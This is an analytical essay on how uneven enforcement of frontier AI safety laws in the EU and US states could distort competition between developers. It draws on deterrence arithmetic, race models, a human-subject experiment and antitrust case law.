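# Selective enforcement and competitive distortion in frontier AI regulation

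## Uneven enforcement and the AI rules it could affect

Selective enforcement means acting against some firms that break a rule but not others whose conduct is comparable. It is an old problem in antitrust, pollution control and banking. It extended to artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026, when safety rules for frontier developers came into force in the European Union and California. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Few such companies exist, with five to ten in the United States according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

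Suppose two frontier AI companies release new models without the risk assessment the law requires. The regulator makes one company withdraw its model until it has done the assessment, and takes no action against the other. Some of the first company's customers then move to the second, whose model has not been assessed either. The public may be no safer than before, and the first company has lost customers for a violation its rival also committed. Yet a regulator with a small staff cannot always stop both companies at once, and if it stops neither, the rule has no practical effect.

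### Selective, sequential and delayed enforcement

Enforcement is selective if two companies, Alder and Birch, both fail to report a serious incident, and the regulator fines Alder but never opens a case against Birch. The reason can be innocent, such as a tip from an Alder employee, or a grudge. The regulator's motive may determine whether a court upholds the fine, but Birch gains the same advantage either way.

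Enforcement is sequential if the regulator takes up comparable firms one after another. For example, a regulator with only one team able to test advanced models might send it to Alder in March and to Birch in September. The two firms will have been treated equally by the end of the year, but in June only Alder has been tested, and nobody outside the regulator's office can tell yet whether Birch will be.

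Delayed enforcement comes after a firm has already benefited from breaking the rule. Birch skips a required evaluation, launches three months early, and signs the customers Alder was hoping for. It pays a fine four years later, long after it has replaced the model. Even if the regulator is equally slow with every firm, the delay rewards those that broke the rule at the expense of those that followed it.

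Uneven enforcement can produce competitive distortion, a change in firms' market positions that comes from the unequal treatment and not from their products or safety. For example, a developer's market share might drop from 30 to 20 percent while its model is under a withdrawal order. The drop is a distortion if the customers go to a rival whose model has the same fault but faces no such order, but not if they leave because the regulator has shown that the developer's model is dangerous and the rival's is sound. In a real case both may happen at once, which makes the distortion hard to measure.

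Unequal rules are different from unequal enforcement. California and New York put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A developer with $400 million in revenue that avoids those duties has not benefited from selective enforcement, because the legislature set the threshold publicly. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to cover large developers as companies, with a trigger such as annual research spending, because they doubt that any technical property of a model will track its dangers for long. A threshold can also shift market shares, but the remedy for a bad one is to amend the law.

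The distinction is less clear when an official decides whom the rule covers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can add a model to the most heavily regulated class based on its capabilities or number of users. If the Commission adds Alder's model but not Birch's equally capable one, the result looks much like selective enforcement, even though no one has broken a rule yet.

Differences in risk can also justify differences in treatment. If Alder's model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and Birch's cannot, a regulator that goes to Alder first is prioritizing the greater danger. It is hard to establish that two firms' conduct is comparable. California and New York both make it a violation for a large developer to depart from its own published safety framework. If Alder has promised a certain test in its framework and Birch has not, only Alder breaks the law when both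 skip it.

### What a violation costs and what it can gain

Economists usually reduce the threat a firm faces to an expected penalty, *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability that the regulator catches and sanctions the firm and *F* is the cost of the sanction. A firm that cares only about money breaks the rule when its gain from doing so exceeds *p* × *F*.

If fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover and Alder and Birch each turn over $20 billion a year, *F* is at most $600 million. Skipping an evaluation would be worth $200 million to either company. Alder puts its chance of a maximum fine at one half, so its expected penalty is $300 million and it complies. Birch has watched the regulator ignore it for years and puts the chance at one in ten, so its expected penalty is $60 million and it skips the evaluation. Only *p* differs between the two companies, which face the same law and the same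 fine. Real firms also weigh their reputation, staff morale and their own view of the danger, so the formula understates some firms' reasons to comply.

A penalty can also change the behaviour of firms that did not receive it, which is called general deterrence. A fine on Alder restrains Birch only if it raises Birch's estimate of *p* or *F*. Birch may conclude from the fine that the regulator is actively enforcing the rules. It may instead conclude that the regulator is too busy with Alder to pursue other firms, or is biased against Alder, and feel safer than before. The arithmetic cannot be used to predict which conclusion a rival will draw.

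Competition between frontier developers raises the gain from a violation, because rivals quickly match each other's advances. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, practically every other frontier company had replicated the approach. When a lead lasts less than a year, three months is a large part of it. In that time a developer can sign up customers who will build products on its model, and spend the revenue on computing power for the next one. Developers are also trying to automate much of their own research, and if they succeed, whoever has the better model will also do research faster.

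A dispute over a U.S. executive order shows that a delay of weeks can matter enough to cause a political fight, though it doesn't show how much the delay would have affected developers. A draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to review new models before release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that President Trump rejected the draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The order he signed in June 2026 allows up to 30 days.

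An order to withdraw a model can hurt a developer far more than a fine, which leaves the model on sale. Each month the model is off the market gives rivals a month to catch up. Withdrawal is therefore the sanction most likely to deter violations, but also the one most likely to distort competition.

### Which rules regulators can enforce

The European Commission has the broadest of these powers. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, wherever the providers are based. The Act uses this term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents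 and protect the models against intruders.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that day, and they became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two competing models can therefore face deadlines two years apart because one went on sale in July 2025 and the other in August. This unequal treatment ends when the later deadline passes.

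The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, does the enforcing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as a ladder:

- It can demand documents and information.
- If those are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code.
- It can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

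A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding in place of further action.

Fines back each enforcement step. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to its model. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe 30 percent of it. Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission must hear the provider before it decides, and must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

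The Commission must also take into account what a provider has promised under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can sign and follow to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. By Christoph's account, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, and other providers can expect more requests for information. This scrutiny is unequal, but the Commission has announced it in advance, and a provider can join the favoured group by signing. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient.

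US states have written the country's binding safety rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) gives for its penalty clause. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

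Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day. The penalty clause applies only to these large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty (*F* = 0).

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model and uses the same two thresholds. Accounts of when it takes effect differ because the legislature changed the date. The first version, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, was to apply from the ninetieth day after it became law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changes the date to January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) gives the same date and reports that Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Older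 descriptions also overstate the penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

New York's RAISE Act will have two enforcers. An office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, and can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required disclosure statement. The Attorney General brings the larger cases and, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), announced a dedicated unit for them in November 2026.

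In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's and carries the same maximum penalties, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). From January 2027, three attorneys general will decide separately whether to sue over what may be the same lapse. The penalty clauses in California and New York don't require an Attorney General who sues one company to sue a rival that has done the same thing. Article 101 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission similar discretion, since it provides that the Commission "may" impose a fine.

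The federal government has no comparable statute, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their skill at cyberattack and defence. Because the test is secret, outsiders will find it hard to check whether two similar models received the same treatment.

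The order rules out any reading that creates mandatory licensing, and it contains no penalty for a developer that does not participate. Developers may still doubt how voluntary the arrangement is. The Brennan Center expects them to fear legal and financial backlash if they release a model without the government's approval. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

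### Three views and four disputed questions

Enforcers thus have wide discretion, and there are three main views of how they should use it. The first is that a regulator that acts against one developer should act at the same time against every rival with the same violation, because otherwise customers will move to those rivals and the risk will move with them. The second is that a regulator with few experts has to choose targets, so it should pursue the most dangerous or most visible cases and rely on them to deter other developers. The third is that discretion is itself the main danger, because officials can use it to help friends and punish critics. Its supporters would limit discretion through fixed criteria, published reasons and court review.

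Much of the disagreement is about facts, and older fields of regulation offer evidence on four of them.

- Does a penalty on one firm restrain its rivals? If it does, a few well-chosen cases can discipline an industry, and pursuing everyone at once wastes scarce staff.
- What does delay cost? If a late fine still deters, it matters little whether Birch's turn comes in March or September. If the market has settled by then, it matters a great deal.
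- Does risky activity move out of the regulator's reach? Alder's customers might go to a developer abroad, or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run it.
- Do firms keep complying when rivals go unpunished? Alder pays for its safety testing every month, and if Birch saves the expense and nothing happens, Alder's managers will need some other reason to go on paying.

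## The case for enforcing against every rival alike

Safety work takes time, and a lead over rivals is very valuable. If a regulator penalizes one violator but not the others, it slows only that developer, whose customers and lead then pass to rivals that may be no safer.

### How one firm's delay becomes its rival's lead

In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, to block many harmless requests too, so that a minor trick for getting round them would rarely reach anything dangerous. A developer that skipped these measures would have had more people free to work on its next model and fewer customers annoyed by blocked requests.

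The value of a lead depends on how strongly the market rewards the firm that arrives first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing for a commercial prize. A developer that arrives at date *T* has a chance of winning proportional to e^(−κ*T*), where κ measures how much speed counts. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a developer that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. Gan chose that value to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of racing, rather than estimating it from market data.

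The formula matters more than the number because it shows that only differences between arrival dates affect the odds. If a rule makes all three developers a month late, they all get their money later, but their odds stay the same. If the rule delays only one, that developer's odds also fall.

A penalty on one developer may also slow its rivals. In Gan's model of three developers, one almost stops its capability research and the other two are free to respond. Those two cut the share of their computing power that they devote to research from 50 to 35 percent, because developers in the model race less hard when they have fewer competitors, and one that has nearly stopped barely counts as a competitor.

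The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas the same limit on all three developers would reduce it to 6 percent. Binding one developer in three therefore achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction. These probabilities come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Even the direction of the rivals' response depends on the relative size of the prize. A small restraint on one developer makes the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps anyway.

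Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In the equilibrium where firms show restraint, the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. A regulator that halts the leader should expect the follower to use the time to catch up as well.

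In this model, however, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so the follower adds none until it overtakes the leader. The regulator would have some time to act against the follower, if it knew how close the follower was to the leader. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival reacts.

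Customers who leave a penalised developer would do no harm if they moved to a safer one. Patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with a proven safety record, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, but buyers of AI struggle to judge safety and may choose on features instead. In the running example of two developers, Alder's customers would pick Birch for its speed or price, whether or not Birch had done its tests.

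Anthropic publicly applied this reasoning on 30 June 2026, when it wrote that rules for the industry should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". The company had an interest in equal treatment. That same day the federal government had lifted an order that had kept Anthropic's two newest models off the general market for more than two weeks, while its rivals kept selling theirs. Equal rules would also make those rivals pay for safeguards that Anthropic already pays for.

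Some critics see such proposals as regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. That answers the worry about start-ups, but not the worry that Anthropic would gain an advantage over rivals its own size. Still, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

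### An illustration with two developers

This example uses invented numbers. Two rivals, Alder and Birch, compete for a prize worth 100. At equal speed, each wins half the time and can expect 50. If only one skips its safety work, it wins 80 percent of the time.

Skipping safety work therefore gains a firm 30 against a careful rival (80 instead of 50). It also gains 30 against a rival that also skips it, because the firm then wins half the time instead of 20 percent. Without a regulator, both firms skip the work, and each expects 50, the same as if both had done it.

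The example now includes a penalty of 60, which a firm pays if the regulator catches it, whether or not it wins the race. The table shows the results of three ways of using the regulator's staff.

| Chance of detection (Alder / Birch) | Expected penalty (Alder / Birch) | Who skips safety work | Chance of winning (Alder / Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 36 / 36 | Neither | 50% / 50% |
| 1.0 / 0.2 | 60 / 12 | Birch | 20% / 80% |
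| 0.4 / 0.4 | 24 / 24 | Both | 50% / 50% |

With a detection chance of 0.6 for each firm, the expected penalty of 36 exceeds the gain of 30 from skipping tests, so both firms run them. Suppose the regulator then keeps its total capacity at 1.2 but moves staff from Birch to Alder, so that it is certain to catch Alder and has a 0.2 chance of catching Birch. Alder still runs its tests, and its expected winnings drop from 50 to 20. Birch skips its tests, which makes it the likely winner, and expects 80 − 12 = 68.

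Dividing enforcement evenly doesn't deter either firm if total capacity is too low, as the last row shows. If budget cuts reduce capacity to 0.8, each firm faces an expected penalty of 24 and both skip. Each then expects 50 − 24 = 26, much less than the 50 it would expect if both were careful. Both firms would be better off under a regulator strong enough to stop them, which is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for equal rules.

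At a penalty of 60, deterring a firm takes a detection chance above 0.5, since 0.5 × 60 = 30, so deterring both takes a total above 1.0. With a total of only 0.8, the regulator could still set Alder's chance at 0.6 and Birch's at 0.2. Alder would then do its tests, but Birch would probably win. A higher penalty would also help. If each firm's detection chance were 0.4, any penalty above 75 would deter both. An announced priority order, which supporters of choosing targets propose as a way to stretch scarce staff, might help too.

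Some real penalties are so low that applying them evenly hardly matters. California's maximum of $1 million per violation gives a developer no financial reason to run a test that costs $2 million, even if detection is certain. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, treats its signatories alike but has no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord can lower risk through better safety work but does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before.

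### Earlier race models and their warning about over-regulation

Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled this kind of race in *To regulate or not* (2019), years before frontier developers faced binding safety laws. They used evolutionary game theory to study which strategies spread through a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. The players race in pairs towards a large prize that takes many steps of development to reach.

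In each round, a safe player gives up some payoff and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player gives up nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1, but a player that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *q*. An unsafe player also has some probability of being detected in each round, and if detected it earns nothing for that round.

When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything the players earn on the way. Two safe players win half the prize each. Two unsafe players also win half each, but *s* times as fast, and they keep the prize with probability 1 − *q*. As a group, the players do better with everyone safe if *s*(1 − *q*) < 1, or equivalently if *q* > 1 − 1/*s*.

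Even so, safe conduct may not spread. Against one safe and one unsafe opponent, an unsafe player wins one and a half prizes in total, the whole prize from the first and half from the second. A safe player wins only half a prize, all of it from the safe opponent. Safety spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *q*) is less than 1, or *q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 50 percent faster, so *s* = 1.5. The two thresholds for the risk of a setback are then 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, players stay safe without any regulator. Between the two thresholds, they would all gain from safety, yet the unsafe strategy takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and in a short race they recommend regulation to restrain unsafe conduct only there.

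The dilemma zone widens when more than two developers race, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones and a larger group is more likely to contain one. This supports enforcing a rule against every rival, since exempting one developer could undo the rule's effect on the rest.

Detection alone does little in a short race. In the main simulations, a player who is caught loses at most 4 in that round, while the prize is 10,000. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, tested a harsher sanction, in which safe players give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival. If the rival is slowed enough, this punishing strategy beats the unsafe one throughout the dilemma zone. A withdrawal order would come closer to this sanction than a fine would.

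In the same models, punishment can go too far. If *s* is 1.5 and the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, the racers earn more on average when all of them are unsafe. Punishment that is effective and demands little of the punisher then suppresses conduct that benefits the group. Rewards for safe players do not have this drawback.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and punishing only those who break a pledge. The players who enforce these pledges act safely only towards others who have pledged, so a developer that refuses to pledge can't easily beat them. When the risk is low, this regime does better in the simulations than punishing all unsafe developers, even though it spares those that never pledged.

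The warning carries less weight for catastrophic risks. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the racers, and by that standard a one-in-four chance of a setback is acceptable if skipping safety makes everyone 50 percent faster. Counting harm to people outside the race would lower the level of risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile. The 2019 model also gives every unsafe player the same detection probability, so it does not directly compare a regulator that watches all developers equally with one that watches only some.

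### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Supporters of equal enforcement sometimes add that a developer that falls behind will cut corners to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar claim with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

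In every round both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned them more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of that rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

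The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People did not play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

In the main analysis, the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the regression the researchers had planned beforehand, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

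The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the effect is smaller and could be due to chance (−0.238, p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to choose Unsafe more often. Winners had also played Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe is faster.

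The game had no regulator and no bystanders who could be harmed. Players fell behind because of their own choices and their opponent's, so a player who was behind had usually been facing an Unsafe opponent. This makes the effect of being behind hard to separate from the effect of the opponent's behavior, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal. Strangers playing an online game for about nine rounds are also a poor proxy for a company with a board, lawyers and a reputation.

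The finding about opponents is more useful for enforcement. It suggests that if Birch breaks a rule and goes unpunished, Alder becomes more likely to break it too, even if Alder is not behind. The experiment gives little reason to think that a setback alone would make Alder careless.

### A rule on one company in a supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also presents a theoretical result about rules that bind only one company. In its model, a supplier builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it to one field. The supplier invests in safety first, the specialist adds to it, and the two share the revenue. If the regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the product can be less safe than it would have been without any rule.

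An example with invented numbers, using the simplest version of the model, shows how. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than the 2 it gets back per unit. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and the supplier earns 3, which is its revenue share of 4 minus its cost of 1.

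Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. The supplier can then leave all the safety work to the specialist, which accepts because it still makes a small profit (3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36). The supplier now earns 3.6, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

Well-chosen safety minimums for both supplier and specialist avoid the loss of safety that a minimum for the specialist alone can cause, and they can leave both companies better off than no rule. In one simulation by Laufer and colleagues, with a supplier and three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone lowered the safety of two of the three products. Safety did not fall in this way when the supplier also had a minimum.

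This is poor evidence for treating rivals alike, because the supplier and the specialist are partners. The supplier does less safety work because its partner must make up the difference in a product that earns money for both. Birch has no share in Alder's product and cannot do less safety work of its own by relying on Alder's. The result supports covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the one that adapts it.

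### Does the penalised developer cut its own safety work?

Selective enforcement could make AI less safe by moving customers from Alder to Birch, which skips its tests. Losing those customers could also push Alder to cut corners, but this is the weakest part of the case because the regulator that enforced against Alder is also watching it.

In the two-developer example, Alder faces certain detection and a penalty of 60. It would skip its safety work only if doing so gained it more than 60, and in the example it gains 30. Falling behind Birch does not change this, because Alder gains the same 30 whether or not Birch is careful. The result would be different if catching up were worth far more than staying level, but the experiment with human players only weakly supports that idea.

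Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 also fits the view that enforcement makes the targeted company follow the rule. While the federal order was in force, the company trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique that prompted the order in more than 99 percent of cases. It accepted that the classifier would interrupt harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and began creating a team to watch 24 hours a day for new ways around its safeguards.

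This is one case, and Anthropic had a strong reason to satisfy the government while its models were off the market. The episode cannot show whether the lost weeks led the company to cut back on safety work that no official was checking. A developer under pressure could obey the law and still cut research that the law does not require, or start on its next model sooner.

Gan's model has a related effect. When every developer must raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, developers also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The faster race cancels part of the benefit, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent.

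Alder is therefore likely to stay careful in the work that the regulator checks while its case is open. During that time, most of the damage from selective enforcement would come through Birch. But once the regulator closes Alder's case and sends its staff to Birch, Alder's chance of detection might fall from 1.0 to 0.2 and its expected penalty from 60 to 12, at a time when it has customers to win back. If the regulator kept moving its whole team back and forth, one of the two developers would always have reason to skip its safety work.

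## The case for choosing targets

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, it had 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) attributes these figures to a Commission official. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. An office of this size cannot examine every provider of general-purpose models at once, so it has to choose targets, and defenders of selective enforcement say it should at least choose them well.

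The first argument for choosing targets is that only a handful of companies train models that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or make a pathogen, and time spent on a small provider's paperwork leaves less for overseeing those companies. Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

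An early case may also influence firms that the regulator has not yet investigated. Christoph offers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, by Christoph's account, platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is one observer's judgement, and studies of antitrust and pollution control test the idea better.

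If a regulator may act against Alder only when it is also ready to act against Birch, each firm's violation protects the other from enforcement. The more firms commit the same violation, the longer all of them can expect to avoid enforcement.

### Firms that asked to wait for their rivals

Companies have asked courts to postpone orders against them while their competitors continued the same practices. In the 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, ordered Moog Industries and C. E. Niehoff to stop charging some customers more than others for the same goods, which the Clayton Act forbids when it harms competition. Moog said it would suffer serious losses if it had to give up pricing practices its competitors still used, and Niehoff said it would go out of business. One appeals court refused to postpone the order against Moog, but another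 postponed the one against Niehoff.

The US Supreme Court ended the conflict in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), which left the timing to the FTC. The Court considered the agency the right body to judge whether the firms formed a single industry, whether a practice that looked universal really was, and whether to deal with the firms together or one by one. The agency also had to decide how to use its money and staff. A court should step in only for a "patent abuse of discretion". A firm also had to raise the point with the agency before it could raise it in court, which Moog had not done.

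Nine years later Universal-Rundle, a more sympathetic company, tried again. It made plumbing fixtures and gave discounts averaging about 10 percent to customers who bought by the truckload. According to its petition, it had 5.75 percent of the market, excluding sales to the retailer Sears, and had lost money for three years. Its five leading competitors each had between 6 and 32 percent, were profitable, and gave truckload discounts of about 18 percent. The appeals court told the FTC to investigate the whole industry first, because otherwise "the giants in the field would be the real benefactors".

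The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). Universal-Rundle's truckload discounts were illegal only because some of its customers could not buy by the truckload and were competing with others that could. The company had shown that its rivals gave similar discounts, but not that those discounts had the same effect on competition. Its only evidence of its own prospective losses was the opinion of its marketing vice president. The Court added that even full proof on both points would not necessarily have obliged the FTC to wait.

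An AI developer would find such proof even harder to get. Universal-Rundle could learn its rivals' discounts from the trade, but an AI company's records of its safety tests and their results are internal. The developer would also have to show that its rival had the same duty.

The Court did limit this discretion, saying that the FTC has no "unbridled power" to bring proceedings that "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry". It did not say how much harm counts as destruction, or what makes a choice arbitrary. An order to withdraw a developer's only advanced model comes closer to destroying a firm than an order about discounts. But because the limit covers only arbitrary choices, the agency mainly needs a reason for its choice, and a shortage of staff or a greater danger would usually be enough. Both decisions concern FTC orders, so they would guide but not bind a state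 court hearing a case under an AI safety law.

EU courts reach a similar result by different reasoning. Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law, but in *Williams v Court of Auditors* (1985) the Court of Justice held that nobody can base a claim on an unlawful advantage that someone else received. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), a case about price coordination among pulp producers, it applied the same principle to fines. A company that has broken the competition rules cannot escape a penalty by pointing out that another company received none, if the other company's situation is not before the court.

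The protection is stronger within a single case, where the Commission must treat comparable participants alike when it sets their fines. If it fined Alder and Birch in one decision, Alder could challenge a fine that was out of proportion to Birch's, but if it pursued only Alder, Alder would have little ground to object to Birch's treatment. The Commission is therefore less exposed to equal-treatment challenges when it proceeds against one firm at a time.

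### Escalation and concentration

The courts allowed regulators to choose their targets but did not say how they should. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, offers an influential answer that describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion. If the firm resists, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the narrow top revokes the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

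The method takes few resources because most cases end at the base. It needs credible penalties at the top, since firms listen to persuasion when they believe that something worse will follow. It also treats firms unequally according to what each one does. Alder and Birch both start with a conversation, and Birch gets a penalty if it is the only one to ignore it. The method's weak point is information, because a regulator that cannot tell real cooperation from a well-written reply will stay at the base with the wrong firms, and rivals cannot see what happens in a private conversation.

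Henrik Lando and Steven Shavell argue for concentrating scarce enforcement effort in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (2004). Enforcement spread across a whole population may be too thin to deter anyone, while the same effort aimed at part of the population can deter that part.

The two-developer example, in which a firm gains 30 by skipping safety work and loses 60 if caught, shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. When a regulator with a capacity of 0.8 divides it evenly, the winner of the race is certain to have skipped its safety work. When the regulator permanently gives Alder 0.6 and Birch 0.2, only Birch skips the work, but Birch wins 80 percent of the time, so the chance that the winner has skipped it falls from 100 to 80 percent.

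That is a small improvement, and Alder bears the burden. Focusing works better on offenders who do not compete with each other, such as speeding drivers on two different roads, because one driver slowing down gives the other no advantage. The case for permanent concentration also applies only to regulators too weak to deter everyone, and it weakens as they gain staff.

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), propose concentrating on one offender and then moving on. Suppose the regulator can see both violations but has lawyers for only one case, and that the penalty is 50. If it picks a violator at random, each firm expects to lose 25 by skipping, less than the gain of 30, so both may well skip. If the regulator instead announces that it will always take Alder first, Alder would be certain to lose 50 by skipping, so it complies. Birch can predict this and knows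 it would be the only violator left, so it complies too. The regulator deters both firms with the resources for one case, and doesn't have to bring that case.

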